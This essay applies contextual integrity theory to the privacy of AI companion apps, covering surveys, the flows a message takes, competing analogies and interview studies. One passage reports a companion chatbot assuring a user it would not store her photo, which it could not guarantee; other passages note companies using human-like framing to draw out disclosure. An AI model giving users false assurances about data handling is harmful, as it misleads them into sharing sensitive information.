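# Contextual integrity and AI companions: what they may remember, infer and disclose

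## Contextual integrity and the path of a message through a companion app

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, however it is marketed. Some companies build chatbots for that purpose. Replika's makers designed it to imitate affection, while Character.AI and Nomi let users invent characters and play out romantic or other scenes with them. People also form attachments to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) counts among the services for AI romance. The platform is the company that runs the chatbot and holds the data.

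Estimates of how many people have an AI companion vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which draws on the same survey. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure of 27% of adult internet users, but it counts anyone who had used a language model for any of seven purposes, including simple entertainment. Within that group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Those who had turned to AI when lonely make up about 5% of all adult internet users, which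 is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 35% said they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Some of these respondents were probably thinking of ordinary assistants. If we leave out entertainment and brief trials, an estimate of roughly 4% to 10% of US adults fits all three polls reasonably well.

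These users disclose a lot. In the Elon survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 73% described themselves as open and honest with it. One respondent tells AI about being bisexual. Another, who has bipolar disorder, tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hides them from family to avoid causing worry, and from a therapist for fear of forced hospital treatment. According to *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), part of the appeal is that AI companions have qualities human friends lack, such as constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance.

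Yet only 31% of the Elon group had much trust that their conversations were private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap among 300 US ChatGPT users. While 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. People who share such information can still care about privacy, just as someone who tells a friend a secret expects the friend to keep it.

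### Privacy as appropriate flow

That expectation is the starting point of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. She developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain why people object to surveillance in public places. Cameras and shopper cards record things that anyone nearby could have seen, so theories built around private places and private facts gave little basis for objecting to them. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divided social life into distinct spheres. Health care, friendship, voting and banking are different contexts, and each has its own norms about personal information. Privacy is intact when information moves according to those norms.

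The 2004 version of contextual integrity distinguished two kinds of norms. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a context, and norms of distribution govern where that information may go afterwards. Friendship shows why both are necessary. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that friends may tell each other almost anything, including their sexual history, but this openness doesn't permit either of them to tell a third person.

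Later, Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, set out a fuller template, in which five parameters describe any flow of information:

- The **subject** is the person whom the information is about.
- The **sender** passes the information on.
- The **recipient** receives it.
- The **information type** is the kind of fact involved, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a vote.
- The **transmission principle** is the condition under which the information passes.

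The template lists senders, recipients and subjects by their social roles. A woman who is both someone's doctor and someone's sister is bound by different norms in each role. The transmission principle is less familiar, although everyone relies on it. Examples include confidentiality, consent, need, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity, where information passes in both directions. Principles can also be elaborate. For example, police in the United States may obtain certain records only with a warrant, which a judge grants only if they show probable cause.

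A change in any one parameter can turn a proper flow into a violation. Suppose a patient tells a physician about a heart condition in confidence. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) notes that the physician may pass the diagnosis to a specialist who needs it, but that patients would be dismayed to learn it had been sold to a marketing company. The sale changes both the recipient and the transmission principle. Only the information type changes if the physician asks about the patient's investments, and only the sender changes if the patient's employer hears of the diagnosis from the physician instead of from the patient. Sometimes the change is hard to spot. Street cameras remove reciprocity even though, as their defenders point out, passers-by can see the same things. A person on the street can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever watches the recording.

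For the same reason, people can't properly judge an information flow from a description that omits a parameter. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, cites two large survey experiments in which people were sensitive to all five parameters and could interpret incomplete descriptions differently. The question "Should the app share my chats?" is incomplete in this way.

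### How Nissenbaum evaluates a new practice

The 2010 book gives a procedure of nine steps for judging a new practice. Some of them only fill in parameters, so it reduces to this sequence:

1. Describe the practice as a set of flows, with all the parameters filled in, and identify the context at a familiar level, such as health care.
2. Find the entrenched norms of that context, meaning its established expectations about which flows are proper, and note where the practice departs from them.
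3. Treat a departure as a prima facie violation, that is, a presumption against the practice which good arguments can overturn.
4. Compare the new flow with the old one. Ask what it does to the interests of everyone affected and to values such as autonomy and fairness, then whether it serves the purposes of the context better or worse, and recommend for or against it.

Nissenbaum defends the presumption in favour of existing norms on the ground that an entrenched norm usually represents a compromise many parties have already reached. Critics can reply that norms often become entrenched because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum grants that this may be so, and hopes that the final comparison will expose bad norms as well as bad innovations. The theory must allow innovations to prevail over existing norms in some cases, or it would condemn every new practice. For example, physicians must report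 certain diseases to public health officials. This departs from strict confidentiality, but Nissenbaum accepts it because stopping the spread of disease is one of the purposes of health care.

The appeal to purposes also changes how one argues about privacy. Suppose an employer wants applicants' medical records. Weighing the employer's interest in healthy staff against the applicants' interest in getting hired might favor either side. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages their own health and possibly that of others. A flow of information can therefore be wrong because it harms medical care, however the two parties' interests balance.

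When there is no earlier practice to compare, Nissenbaum's 2011 essay recommends starting with the purposes of the activity and working out which norms would support it. Her example is a politician's website where citizens can "talk back". No established rule covers the digital traces they leave, but frank political discussion needs freedom from monitoring, which is enough to rule out harvesting the data. AI companions pose a related difficulty because they resemble several older things (a friend, a diary, a therapist, a commercial service) whose norms conflict.

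### Why not secrecy, control or consent?

On Nissenbaum's contextual account, patients lose no privacy by telling a doctor about a symptom. She rejects the view that privacy means secrecy because it treats all sharing as a loss, which makes privacy always seem to stand in the way of something useful. On that view, people who confide in a chatbot would give up their privacy by typing. The secrecy view also makes it easier to think that a fact shared with one person is available to everybody, though nobody believes this about confessions to a priest.

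The legal philosopher Charles Fried offers a more popular definition. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quotes him as equating privacy with "the control we have over information about ourselves". Nissenbaum treats the subject's control as one transmission principle among many, appropriate only in some settings. Taxpayers, for example, must report their earnings whether they like it or not, and this does not violate their privacy. A lack of control also doesn't explain every objection. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data about Facebook users, people objected both to the missing consent and because they thought a firm of that kind should not receive the data. Control is also a problem when a message concerns two people, because one of them cannot consent for the other.

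Notice and consent puts the control view into practice. A company publishes a privacy policy, and users who keep using the service are treated as having agreed to it. Most people do not read these policies, but Nissenbaum argues that better drafting would not help much, because of what the 2011 essay calls the transparency paradox. A policy that describes every flow is too long and technical to understand, while a short one leaves out details that matter, such as who the business partners are and what they do with the data. Patients only half understand the consent forms they sign for surgery. Those forms still work tolerably well because patients can also rely on medical training, licensing and professional codes, whereas online users have only the agreement.

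### One message and its recipients

Suppose a married man types into a companion app, "I think I'm gay and I haven't told my wife." The message contains several types of information, including his sexual orientation, his uncertainty about it and the fact that he is hiding it. It also has two subjects, the man and his wife, who does not know that the conversation exists.

The table lists seven places the sentence could go. Apps differ in design, and a given message may reach only some of these places.

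| Step | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | The user | The companion, and the platform behind it | The user and his wife | The message, word for word | Voluntary confiding, with storage under the terms of service |
| Saved memory | The platform | The companion, in later conversations | The user and his wife | A summary, such as "questioning his sexuality; wife unaware" | Automatic reuse, without a new request from the user |
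| Inference | The platform's analysis software | The platform | The user and his wife | Conclusions he did not state, such as "depressed" or "likely to divorce" | Automatic derivation from data the platform already holds |
| Model provider | The platform | An outside company whose model writes the reply | The user and his wife | The message, the recent chat and any relevant memories | A contract between the two companies |
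| Human reviewer | The platform | An employee or contractor | The user and his wife | An excerpt of the chat, with or without an account name | The platform's review rules, for instance after an automatic flag |
| Tracker | The user's phone or browser, running code that the platform installed | An analytics or advertising company | The user | A device identifier, times and screens visited, and possibly text | A commercial arrangement, with notice in a privacy policy |
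| Buyer | The platform | A company that acquires it or its database | The user and his wife | The archive of logs, memories and inferences | Sale |

Other possible recipients include the character's creator, if the platform lets creators read chats, and a court that orders disclosure. A stranger might find the log in a leaked database. The wife herself might see a notification on a shared screen.

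Even the first row contains two flows. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants. The same disclosure seemed fine to people when they thought of telling it to a patient, non-judging assistant, but not when they thought of telling it to a company that keeps data.

Memory changes the terms on which a user shares information, even though the recipient is nominally the same. Without memory, a remark belongs to the conversation in which the user made it. Taheri and colleagues argue that memory shifts the transmission principle from temporary and limited to persistent and global. In their example, a diagnosis that someone mentions while asking about medication comes up again while they plan dinner. Similarly, the married man's confession might affect the answer when he asks for an anniversary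 restaurant.

A platform that does not run its own language model has to send the conversation to a model provider. This step is easy to overlook because it happens while the user waits for a reply. The model does not itself retain earlier messages, so the app typically sends them again for each new reply, and a single sentence may be sent dozens of times in an evening.

An inference counts as a separate flow because it produces a new type of information. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum describes a chain in which analysts derive "higher-order" facts from "lower-order" ones, as when the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their purchases. She argues that the norms for information about pregnancy apply to the result, even if the company obtained the shopping records properly.

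Trackers are harder for the theory to handle. A record that a particular phone opened a particular screen at 1:12 a.m. hardly belongs to any information type, and Nissenbaum concedes that contextual norms cannot be applied to data that seems to have no meaning. The same record can become revealing when someone combines it with others, or if the screen carries the name of a character written for men who are coming out.

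The template also has no parameter for how data is used. If the platform keeps the message and later uses it to train a model or choose advertisements, the data may never leave the company, and the sender, recipient, subject and information type can all stay the same. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, has proposed adding use as a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum finds the idea increasingly persuasive because a company barred from receiving another's data can get it by buying that company, and almost all privacy policies allow such takeovers.

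## Friend, diary, therapist or service: which norms apply

Nobody has settled which context an AI companion belongs to. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) say that norms for conversations with AI are not yet established.

This gap is easy to overstate. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) warns that people who treat AI as new ethical territory tend to write new principles before looking at existing norms. Nissenbaum made a similar complaint about the internet in the 2011 essay. A bank's customers expect the same confidentiality in a branch, on the telephone and on a website. For less familiar cases, she recommends looking for an older activity with the same function, even if the actions differ. People use both search engines and library catalogues to find things out, so she thinks search companies should keep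 search histories strictly confidential and perhaps delete them promptly, as many public libraries do with their records.

For companions, this method produces several answers. The table sets out five analogies and the ordinary expectations that come with each.

| Analogy | Remembering | Inferring | Telling others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or partner | Welcome, though human memory is selective | Normal, within the limits of tact | Only with permission or in an emergency |
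| Diary | Complete, until the writer destroys it | None | None |
| Therapist | Professional records | Part of the job, for the sake of treatment | Only with consent, to prevent serious harm or where the law requires it |
| Entertainment product | Enough to continue the story | Tastes, for recommendations | Restricted, as with video rental records |
| Ordinary online service | As the privacy policy provides | As the privacy policy provides | Suppliers, advertisers and buyers, with notice |

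### The case for each analogy

The best support for the friend analogy is the companies' own marketing. Nissenbaum argues that a firm that calls its website a university, a bank or a friendship network tells the public how to understand the site and invites judgement by the matching norms. A platform that sells a caring companion likewise invites judgement by the norms of friendship. Friends are welcome to remember what they are told, and a man who tells a friend that he is gay will probably be hurt if the friend has forgotten by the following week. Friends also draw conclusions about each other all the time, but they mostly keep the awkward ones to themselves, and they are not supposed to pass on a secret like his.

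The norms of friendship are hard to enforce on a companion. As one companion user told Chiu and Foote (2026) in an interview, people who spread a friend's secrets lose the friend. A companion has nothing comparable to lose. It may "confide" a fear in return, but it risks nothing by doing so, so there is none of the mutual exposure that helps keep friends discreet.

A diary avoids this problem because it has no reader. Cheon and colleagues point out that users don't address their messages to a particular person or post them for others to read, and Taheri and colleagues cite research in which disabled users treated chatbots "kind of like a diary". On this view the platform may store everything, but nobody may analyse or repeat it, so the diary is the strictest of the five analogies on inference. The analogy fits chatbots poorly because people usually write to them for the answers, and it leaves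 out the company that stores the messages.

Telephone law offers a better model for that company. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, discusses a US statute that lets telephone company staff intercept a call only as needed to provide the service or protect the company's rights and property. They may monitor calls at random only to check quality. She calls this a brilliant compromise, because laxer rules might discourage intimate and political conversation. A companion platform could claim the same limited access for maintenance and for stopping abuse. But unlike a telephone company, which carries words between two people, the platform also takes part in the conversation.

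The argument for the therapist analogy starts from what people tell companions, including suicidal thoughts and shameful secrets. Treatment for such things depends on candour, which depends on confidentiality. A therapist may keep notes and is supposed to draw inferences, since a diagnosis is one. Unlike friendship, therapy also has worked-out exceptions to confidentiality. As Cheon and colleagues summarise the US rules, a clinician may generally break confidentiality when there is a serious and often imminent risk, but only as far as necessary and only to someone who can prevent the harm. Some California rules also require that the therapist could reasonably identify or foresee the victim.

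No professional with a duty of confidentiality takes part in a companion chat. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that an AI therapist could break confidences needlessly by raising the alarm too readily, or fail to protect people by doing so too rarely. Patients who can't predict which it will do may hold back. A platform might also take over the therapist's licence to diagnose and warn, but none of the duties that go with it. In that case, its users would be better off with the norms of friendship.

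Many companion chats are fiction, which is the main reason to treat the apps as entertainment. "I think I'm gay and I haven't told my wife" could be a line that a user wrote for an invented character. If so, a platform that records it as a fact about the user has made a mistake. Entertainment norms are also stricter than one might expect. The US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 limits what video rental shops may disclose about their customers' choices, and Nissenbaum argues that online sellers should observe the same limits whether or not the statute covers them. She also notes that liberal democracies let people read and watch without supervision. The same reasoning extends easily to role play. The analogy fails when a user slips from play into confession, perhaps within a single message.

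Finally, a companion app is an online service, but that describes how the company delivers and finances the activity and leaves open what the activity is for. The user opens an account and accepts the terms, and the company needs some data to run the model, bill customers and stop abuse. None of the other analogies accounts for the servers, staff and suppliers. A defender of the service analogy can add that adults know they are using a company's software. But Nissenbaum, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, notes that people pay for private schools and hospitals without accepting that market norms should govern everything inside them. She argues in the 2015 article that if "context" simply meant a company's business model, each company would decide for itself which information flows were proper.

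These analogies differ less than they seem to over disclosure. It would be wrong for a friend, a therapist or a video shop to sell someone's confidences to an advertiser, and a diary can't sell them. Only the service analogy allows the sale, on the grounds that a privacy policy mentioned it. The analogies differ more over memory, inference and emergencies. On inference, for example, a therapist ought to notice that the married man sounds depressed, a friend might, and a diary can't.

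One way to settle these disagreements is to let the norms depend on the activity, so that role play would get the norms of entertainment and a confession would get those of friendship or therapy. Google ignored such differences when it used its email network to launch a social network called Buzz, which provoked outrage because people write emails in many unrelated parts of their lives. But to sort companion chats by activity, a platform would have to analyse every message, and the norms of a diary forbid that.

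Cheon and colleagues propose a simpler baseline in which a company may use a conversation only to produce responses, and must justify any other use or transfer. They accept some screening for abuse if the company discloses its scope and standards. They place the burden of proof on the company because it holds far more information and power than the user. They acknowledge that this is a value judgement, not a norm they observed among users. Under this baseline, a company would have to justify using conversations for advertising. The baseline gives much less guidance on memory, because saved memories are meant to shape later responses.

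### One disclosure, two recipients

All five analogies involve a single confidant or none, but a message to a companion reaches both a conversation partner and a company. Chiu and Foote describe this using the communication scholar Philipp Masur's distinction between horizontal privacy, which is privacy towards other individuals (here, the companion), and vertical privacy, which is privacy towards institutions such as the platform. The two are separate on a social network, where a woman can trust her sister and distrust the site that carries their messages, but they merge with a companion because the platform creates and runs the conversation partner.

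The interviews by Taheri and colleagues showed that the norms for the two recipients can be opposite. It makes sense to tell everything relevant to a partner that seems not to judge, because candour carries no social penalty and improves the help, but to tell a company that keeps data as little as possible and leave out names. Users may also want the companion to remember a confession like the married man's and the company to delete it, but in most designs the companion's memory and the company's data are the same record. Some users Chiu and Foote interviewed worried more about losing their chats than about the platform having them.

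Researchers use the term "context collapse" for a related problem, in which a technology merges audiences that used to be separate, as when an employer reads a joke that someone posted for friends. Social network users can often limit the damage by choosing who sees a post, but users of an AI companion have no setting that keeps their chats from the company, unless the software runs on their own device or the company has made itself unable to read the chats.

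A sceptic might reply that the company is the only recipient and the companion is just its interface. Register and colleagues draw a distinction that helps to clarify this issue. A system has weak access when it merely acquires information, as a security camera does, while an observer has strong access when it perceives or understands that information. They think AI agents may have strong access relatively soon if understanding meaning is enough. If strong access requires conscious experience, they think this is less likely, though not impossible.

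If the sceptic is right and the companion has only weak access, a conversation that the company had sealed off from its staff could be more private than any talk with a human. Register and colleagues give the example of "accessless" therapy, in which patients could speak without fear of judgement because no one would be there to judge. The horizontal side would still matter, because people decide what to say based on how the companion seems to them, and the company ends up with what they say either way.

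### Who owns a shared secret?

Sandra Petronio's Communication Privacy Management (CPM) theory describes in more detail what people expect of a confidant. People think of private information as something they own, with a boundary around it. Anyone they tell comes inside the boundary and becomes a co-owner. According to the CPM Center, the theory's research centre, the original owner still expects to keep total control, while the confidant takes on responsibility for the information.

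The two must then coordinate their rules about who else may know, and how much. When they fail, the result is what Petronio calls turbulence. *Communication Privacy Management Theory*, by Petronio, Child and Hall, gives the example of Jamie, who asks why Quinn told other people about their conversation. Quinn answers that it is Quinn's health too. Neither is obviously wrong, and they will have to work out a new rule or trust each other less.

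The idea of ownership fits poorly with contextual integrity because Nissenbaum denies that privacy is control over information. The two theories can still work together if Petronio's is used to describe how confidants set their rules and Nissenbaum's is used to judge the resulting information flows. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) takes roughly this approach, relying mainly on contextual integrity and using Petronio's theory as a "relational vocabulary" for the expectations that intimate disclosure creates.

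Chiu and Foote argue that co-ownership of a secret is only simulated with a companion. A user confides as if to a friend, comes to feel that the secret belongs to them both, and expects the companion to guard it. But the companion cannot guard it. Community Data Science's *When AI Feels Like a Confidant* summarizes the research briefly: "AI companions do not have agency over boundaries. The platform does." The platform decides how long to keep the chat, who may read it and what else to do with it, and it can change those decisions without asking the user.

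A companion can adapt to changing privacy rules to a modest extent, although Chiu and Foote write that it cannot and contrast its precise memory with human forgetting. A user can ask a chatbot not to mention a subject again, and Chiu and Foote themselves report that some apps let people remove particular conversations from the companion's memory. This is a limited form of coordination. The stronger point is that such a request may not affect the company's copy, and the companion can't make a promise on the company's behalf. A human friend can also betray a confidence, but has to decide to do so and can be held to account. The platform may pass on a user's secret even if the companion never brings it up in conversation.

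### Data processing "with a human face"

Why do people extend a friend's trust to software whose owner they may distrust? Register and colleagues describe human-AI relationships as "information processing with a human face". They use the term "quasi-relationships" for patterns of interaction that mimic human relationships in some ways, whether or not the AI counts as a real companion.

In their account, fluent and friendly conversation leads people to treat the software socially. Over repeated conversations, users develop rapport and a habit of mutual disclosure, so they tell it more. Companies have an incentive to strengthen these tendencies because they increase engagement. Some may also use dark patterns, design tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as revealing more. Once users have disclosed information, the software can draw inferences from it, engineers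 find it hard to delete it from a trained model, and third parties may have access to it. Many other technologies share these features, but companions are distinctive because they get people to disclose so much more.

Register and colleagues list four ways in which AI systems can change an information flow. The system may collect new types of information, bring in third parties, act as a new kind of recipient, or follow new transmission rules. They illustrate the first with a doctor who can read minds. The patient and the setting are the same, but the doctor now learns things the patient never chose to say. A companion that infers a diagnosis from ordinary chat does much the same.

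The evidence for the psychological half is mixed. Some studies find that human-like machines make people uncomfortable, which can lead them to disclose less, though the discomfort may fade for some users as they get used to the software. Register and colleagues call their own predictions tentative.

If the account is broadly right, it strengthens the friend analogy. A company that obtained a secret by making its product act like a friend has little justification for handling that secret as an online shop would. Although the company can't be anyone's friend, it can follow the rule that friends don't pass secrets on. According to the report by PrivaCI (2026), participants at a June symposium on contextual integrity made the related point that framing AI agents as human-like can mask commercial incentives and corporate control.

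### Could norms drift towards whatever platforms do?

Because contextual integrity starts from established expectations, companies seem to benefit under it from changing them. If every platform keeps intimate chats for years and mines them for advertising, users will come to expect it, and critics can then say that the theory offers no grounds for objection. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, once said that Facebook had changed privacy norms by changing how information flowed.

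Nissenbaum answers Zuckerberg by tying norms to social domains such as health care and family life, whose purposes don't change whenever a company updates its software. Even a well-established practice can be illegitimate if it damages those purposes. If a context were simply a technical platform, she argues, whatever the platform made possible would be legitimate, and Zuckerberg would be right by definition. When there was strong support for letting people delete tracking cookies, for example, companies found other ways to follow them from site to site, and nobody would have grounds to criticise those workarounds.

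Nissenbaum's history of the telephone also shows that norms can become stricter as a technology spreads. In 1928, in *Olmstead v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to tap telephones without a warrant. It reversed itself in 1967, in *Katz v. United States*. Nissenbaum thinks the later court was right because telephone conversations had by then become an integral part of social life. The norms for confiding in software could become stricter in the same way.

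Putting up with a practice also doesn't mean approving of it. The PrivaCI report covers a survey by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, in which 598 people judged flows of AI-generated conclusions about a person. The more resigned people were about digital privacy, the less appropriate they found these flows. The result was unexpected and the survey wasn't specifically about companions, but if resignation weakened norms, more resigned people would have found the flows more appropriate.

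These replies are weaker where no earlier practice exists. As the PrivaCI report acknowledges, it is hard to tell whether contextual integrity describes or prescribes norms that people are still negotiating. Companies can exploit that uncertainty. At the same symposium, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes users' expectations until a doubtful flow of information looks acceptable.

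To remedy this, Apthorpe proposes adding a second test, data minimisation, the rule in European law that personal data must be limited to what a stated purpose requires. A company that has manipulated expectations may still be unable to show that it needs the data. But it can also get around this test by stating a broad purpose. A platform that promises a lifelong friend could claim to need every message forever, and any limit would then have to come from the norms of friendship.

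### Contextual integrity as a checklist

The other common criticism is about how researchers use the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models, five on chatbots and four on agents that act for users. They checked whether each study treated privacy as appropriate flow, judged flows by norms, specified the five parameters and carried out the final ethical evaluation.

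Seven of the nine filled in all the parameters. Only one met the requirement on the definition of privacy, while the others relied on older ideas, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data. None met the requirements on norms or ethical evaluation.

The studies mostly used laws or survey answers in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to both. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Survey answers record preferences, which may conflict with a norm that serves everyone, such as doctors' duty to report certain diseases. For companions, this means neither a lawful privacy policy nor a poll in which most users object to a flow settles whether the flow is proper, although the poll is evidence about what the norm might be.

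They also found that none of the nine studies allowed for language models' tendency to change their answers when someone rewords a question or reorders the options. Anyone who asks a model whether a companion's data practices are appropriate should therefore be wary of a single answer.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu grant that the criticized studies remain useful, and that researchers may borrow parts of the framework if they claim no more than those parts support. They also suggest that agreement on norms may require deliberation among academics, officials and industry. That would take time, and people are already using companions. Interviews can help in the meantime because they show how people reason as well as what they prefer. Taheri and colleagues used interviews, but their participants had much more developed norms for the assistant than for the company behind it.

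Saved memory shows why the step that all nine studies left out matters a great deal for companions. A user gains continuity and doesn't have to repeat painful facts. The company gains a more engaging product and a lasting record, while the married man's wife, who appears in that record, gains nothing. Companionship benefits from a partner who remembers, but it suffers if people hold back because they fear the record. Weighing these effects, an evaluator could approve of the companion's recall and still condemn the company for keeping a copy indefinitely. A checklist with a single box for "recipient" would not distinguish the companion from the company.

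## What users say they expect: interviews, forum posts and a survey experiment

Many users distinguish between the companion and the company when they explain what they will and won't say. Evidence about their expectations comes mainly from three sets of interviews, a collection of forum posts and one survey experiment.

| Study | Participants or material | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and Foote | Interviews in early 2025 with 15 companion users aged 18 to 44, ten of whom mainly used Replika | People who had quit, sceptics and non-users |
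| Ma and colleagues | Interviews in English or Chinese with 17 adults who had had an AI partner, on 14 platforms between them | Minors, and people who keep such relationships private |
| Taheri and colleagues | Interviews with 12 disabled US adults who used general assistants or had cut back | People who are less at ease with technology |
| Azam and colleagues | 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit communities, November 2024 to November 2025 | Users who never post about privacy |
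| Tran and colleagues | A survey experiment with 300 US adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly | People who use only dedicated companion apps |

The interviews and posts can't show how common a view is. The samples are also skewed. In the study by Ma and colleagues, some people declined to take part after asking their AI partners, and two participants joined because their partners encouraged them.

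### Trusting the companion, doubting the company

Companions appeal as confidants partly because they don't know anyone else. One Replika user told Chiu and Foote that a bot offers more privacy than a person because there is no risk of it telling somebody. A woman in Ma and colleagues' study complained that people take screenshots of her chats and gossip about her, and said she feels safe with AI. A man whose relationship with a Character.AI partner had ended thought that a human ex might use his secrets against him but that the AI never would.

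These users expect a companion to be as discreet as a good friend, and they think it has fewer opportunities to betray them. It does have fewer opportunities to gossip, as long as nobody else sees the screen. But the company that runs it could also betray their confidence, as many of them realised. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees said the company behind the app caused more privacy concerns than the technology did.

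Attitudes to the company varied widely. One participant had studied the privacy rules before starting, and another was confident that the provider would use the data prudently. Others had given up worrying. Some accepted that their chats would help improve the software, but remembered past data breaches. Several at first felt more comfortable with small firms than with large technology companies, but then wondered whether a small firm could afford good security. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one man trusted the company behind Nomi because he had talked on the chat service Discord with its chief executive, who told him that the data was encrypted.

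Six participants in Taheri and colleagues' study found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell people. One of them had told ride-hailing drivers that they were blind so the drivers would call out on arrival, and some drivers had cancelled the trip, which an assistant doesn't do. All six knew that a company also received the information, but none said this affected what they shared about disability.

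Three others thought mainly about the company and told assistants less than they would tell someone they trusted. Two of the three were among the lightest users, so unfamiliarity may explain part of their caution. One of the three said that having a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreting service made it possible to withhold information from AI, and that many blind people have neither.

Another participant, who has an anxiety disorder, used ChatGPT without an account because they feared its judgement. They had asked it which jobs would suit someone who needs gentle feedback, and it replied, in effect, that they should learn to take criticism. After that, they avoided giving it enough information to form a picture of them. Most users in these studies, by contrast, valued AI for not judging them.

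### How intimacy changes what people disclose

Expectations also change over time. Ma and colleagues asked about three stages of a relationship, which they called exploration, intimacy and dissolution. Sixteen of their 17 participants started out of curiosity, and only one set out to date an AI. One woman first asked ChatGPT for workout advice, then talked to it about her unhappy marriage, and eventually bought rings and held a wedding ceremony with it.

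All 17 participants said they disclosed more as they grew closer to their AI partners. Some had come to need these conversations. One woman said she could have either privacy or her partner, and would choose her partner "over privacy every single day". Chiu and Foote heard similar accounts of gradual disclosure, and one of their participants said it was easy to overshare by mistake. Another was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed like "the very intelligent box", than with a companion that seemed to have an identity.

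Taheri and colleagues found that disabled users of general assistants, by contrast, usually disclosed a need instead of a diagnosis. For example, they asked for wheelchair-accessible outings without naming their condition. They gave a diagnosis when the question was medical or when they expected that naming the condition would save a long explanation. A task limits what an assistant needs to know, whereas almost anything about a person's life might be relevant to a companion.

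A companion chatbot can encourage or discourage disclosure. A woman in the study by Ma and colleagues wanted to send her AI partner a photo but was worried about privacy. The chatbot told her not to worry and said that it wouldn't store the picture. She then sent one of herself in a new dress by the sea. In the terms of contextual integrity, the chatbot had offered her a transmission principle, that the photo would not be kept, although it had no control over what the company stored. Another participant stopped sending pictures of his face after his companion objected. These two cases don't show how often companions influence disclosure.

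Some users also applied the rule of confidentiality to themselves. The woman who had married ChatGPT posted some of their intimate conversations online without asking it. She felt so guilty that she deleted the posts and then confessed to it. As she saw it, they agreed that general updates were fine to share but that some things should stay between them. She was following a norm of friendship and expected it to apply to both sides.

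Users don't always want companies to delete their data when a relationship ends. People often erase traces of a human ex or worry about what the ex still has, but 11 of the 17 stressed keeping the memory of an AI relationship. Many saved screenshots or exported the whole chat history. One man moved his partner to a different platform and left the old data in place because it felt like part of her. Prompt deletion would protect such users' privacy, but they want to decide for themselves when the record disappears.

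Users often don't get to decide when a relationship with a companion ends. Some relationships ended because the platform changed its model or tightened its rules on sexual content. One woman lost access to a companion when the user who had created the character withdrew it. She wrote a farewell story for a different partner after learning that its creator had sold it. A creator can therefore end a relationship that the user thought involved only two parties.

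### Which information flows people object to

The most common worry in Ma and colleagues' study, shared by 11 of the 17 participants, was that other people, especially friends, relatives or colleagues, would see their conversations. One man described a case much like the married man's: some people discover through a companion that they are gay, and he asked what would happen if their parents, partner or wife found out. Seven participants worried about the platform's monitoring and use of data. Six worried that the AI partner itself might learn or remember too much, and six mentioned gaps in the law. One participant in this last group noted that US courts can't compel spouses to testify against each other, but nothing similar protects conversations with an AI partner.

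These numbers come from open-ended interviews, so they show which worries came up but are a poor guide to how strongly people held them. They do show that participants distinguished between recipients. Someone fairly relaxed about a company storing a chat on its servers could still dread a sister reading it.

*Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* describes more specific objections. Azam, Karim and Das searched Reddit communities about companion apps for privacy-related keywords. They sorted the results with ChatGPT's help, checked its relevance decisions by hand, and grouped the complaints into four recurring concerns that roughly follow the course of a user's time on a platform.

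**Excessive demands at the start.** People objected to uploading identity documents or selfies to prove their age. One asked why anyone should have to do this just to talk to imaginary characters. Another noted that a passport number is hard to replace after a leak. A third wanted to try a companion but balked at connecting an email account, because they thought a companion didn't need to read their email. In contextual integrity terms, these users thought these types of information belonged to other contexts, such as banking or office work.

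Users became more sensitive about privacy as their chats became intimate. One person said stored memories were like being under surveillance at home while talking with friends. Another cancelled a subscription and deleted everything after a policy change because the company would use private role play to train its models. A third deleted their account after finding that a companion had saved details about social anxiety and a traumatic experience. Some regarded role play as a confession and others as a story they had written, but neither group thought the company was free to reuse it.

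Some users were unsure what the company behind a chatbot does with their data. One couldn't tell whether a shield icon meant that chats wouldn't be used for training, because the icon didn't match the privacy notice. Another was alarmed when a chatbot guessed that the user lived in Germany. Azam and colleagues found that people often didn't distinguish between training, profiling and moderation, but had a general feeling of being watched.

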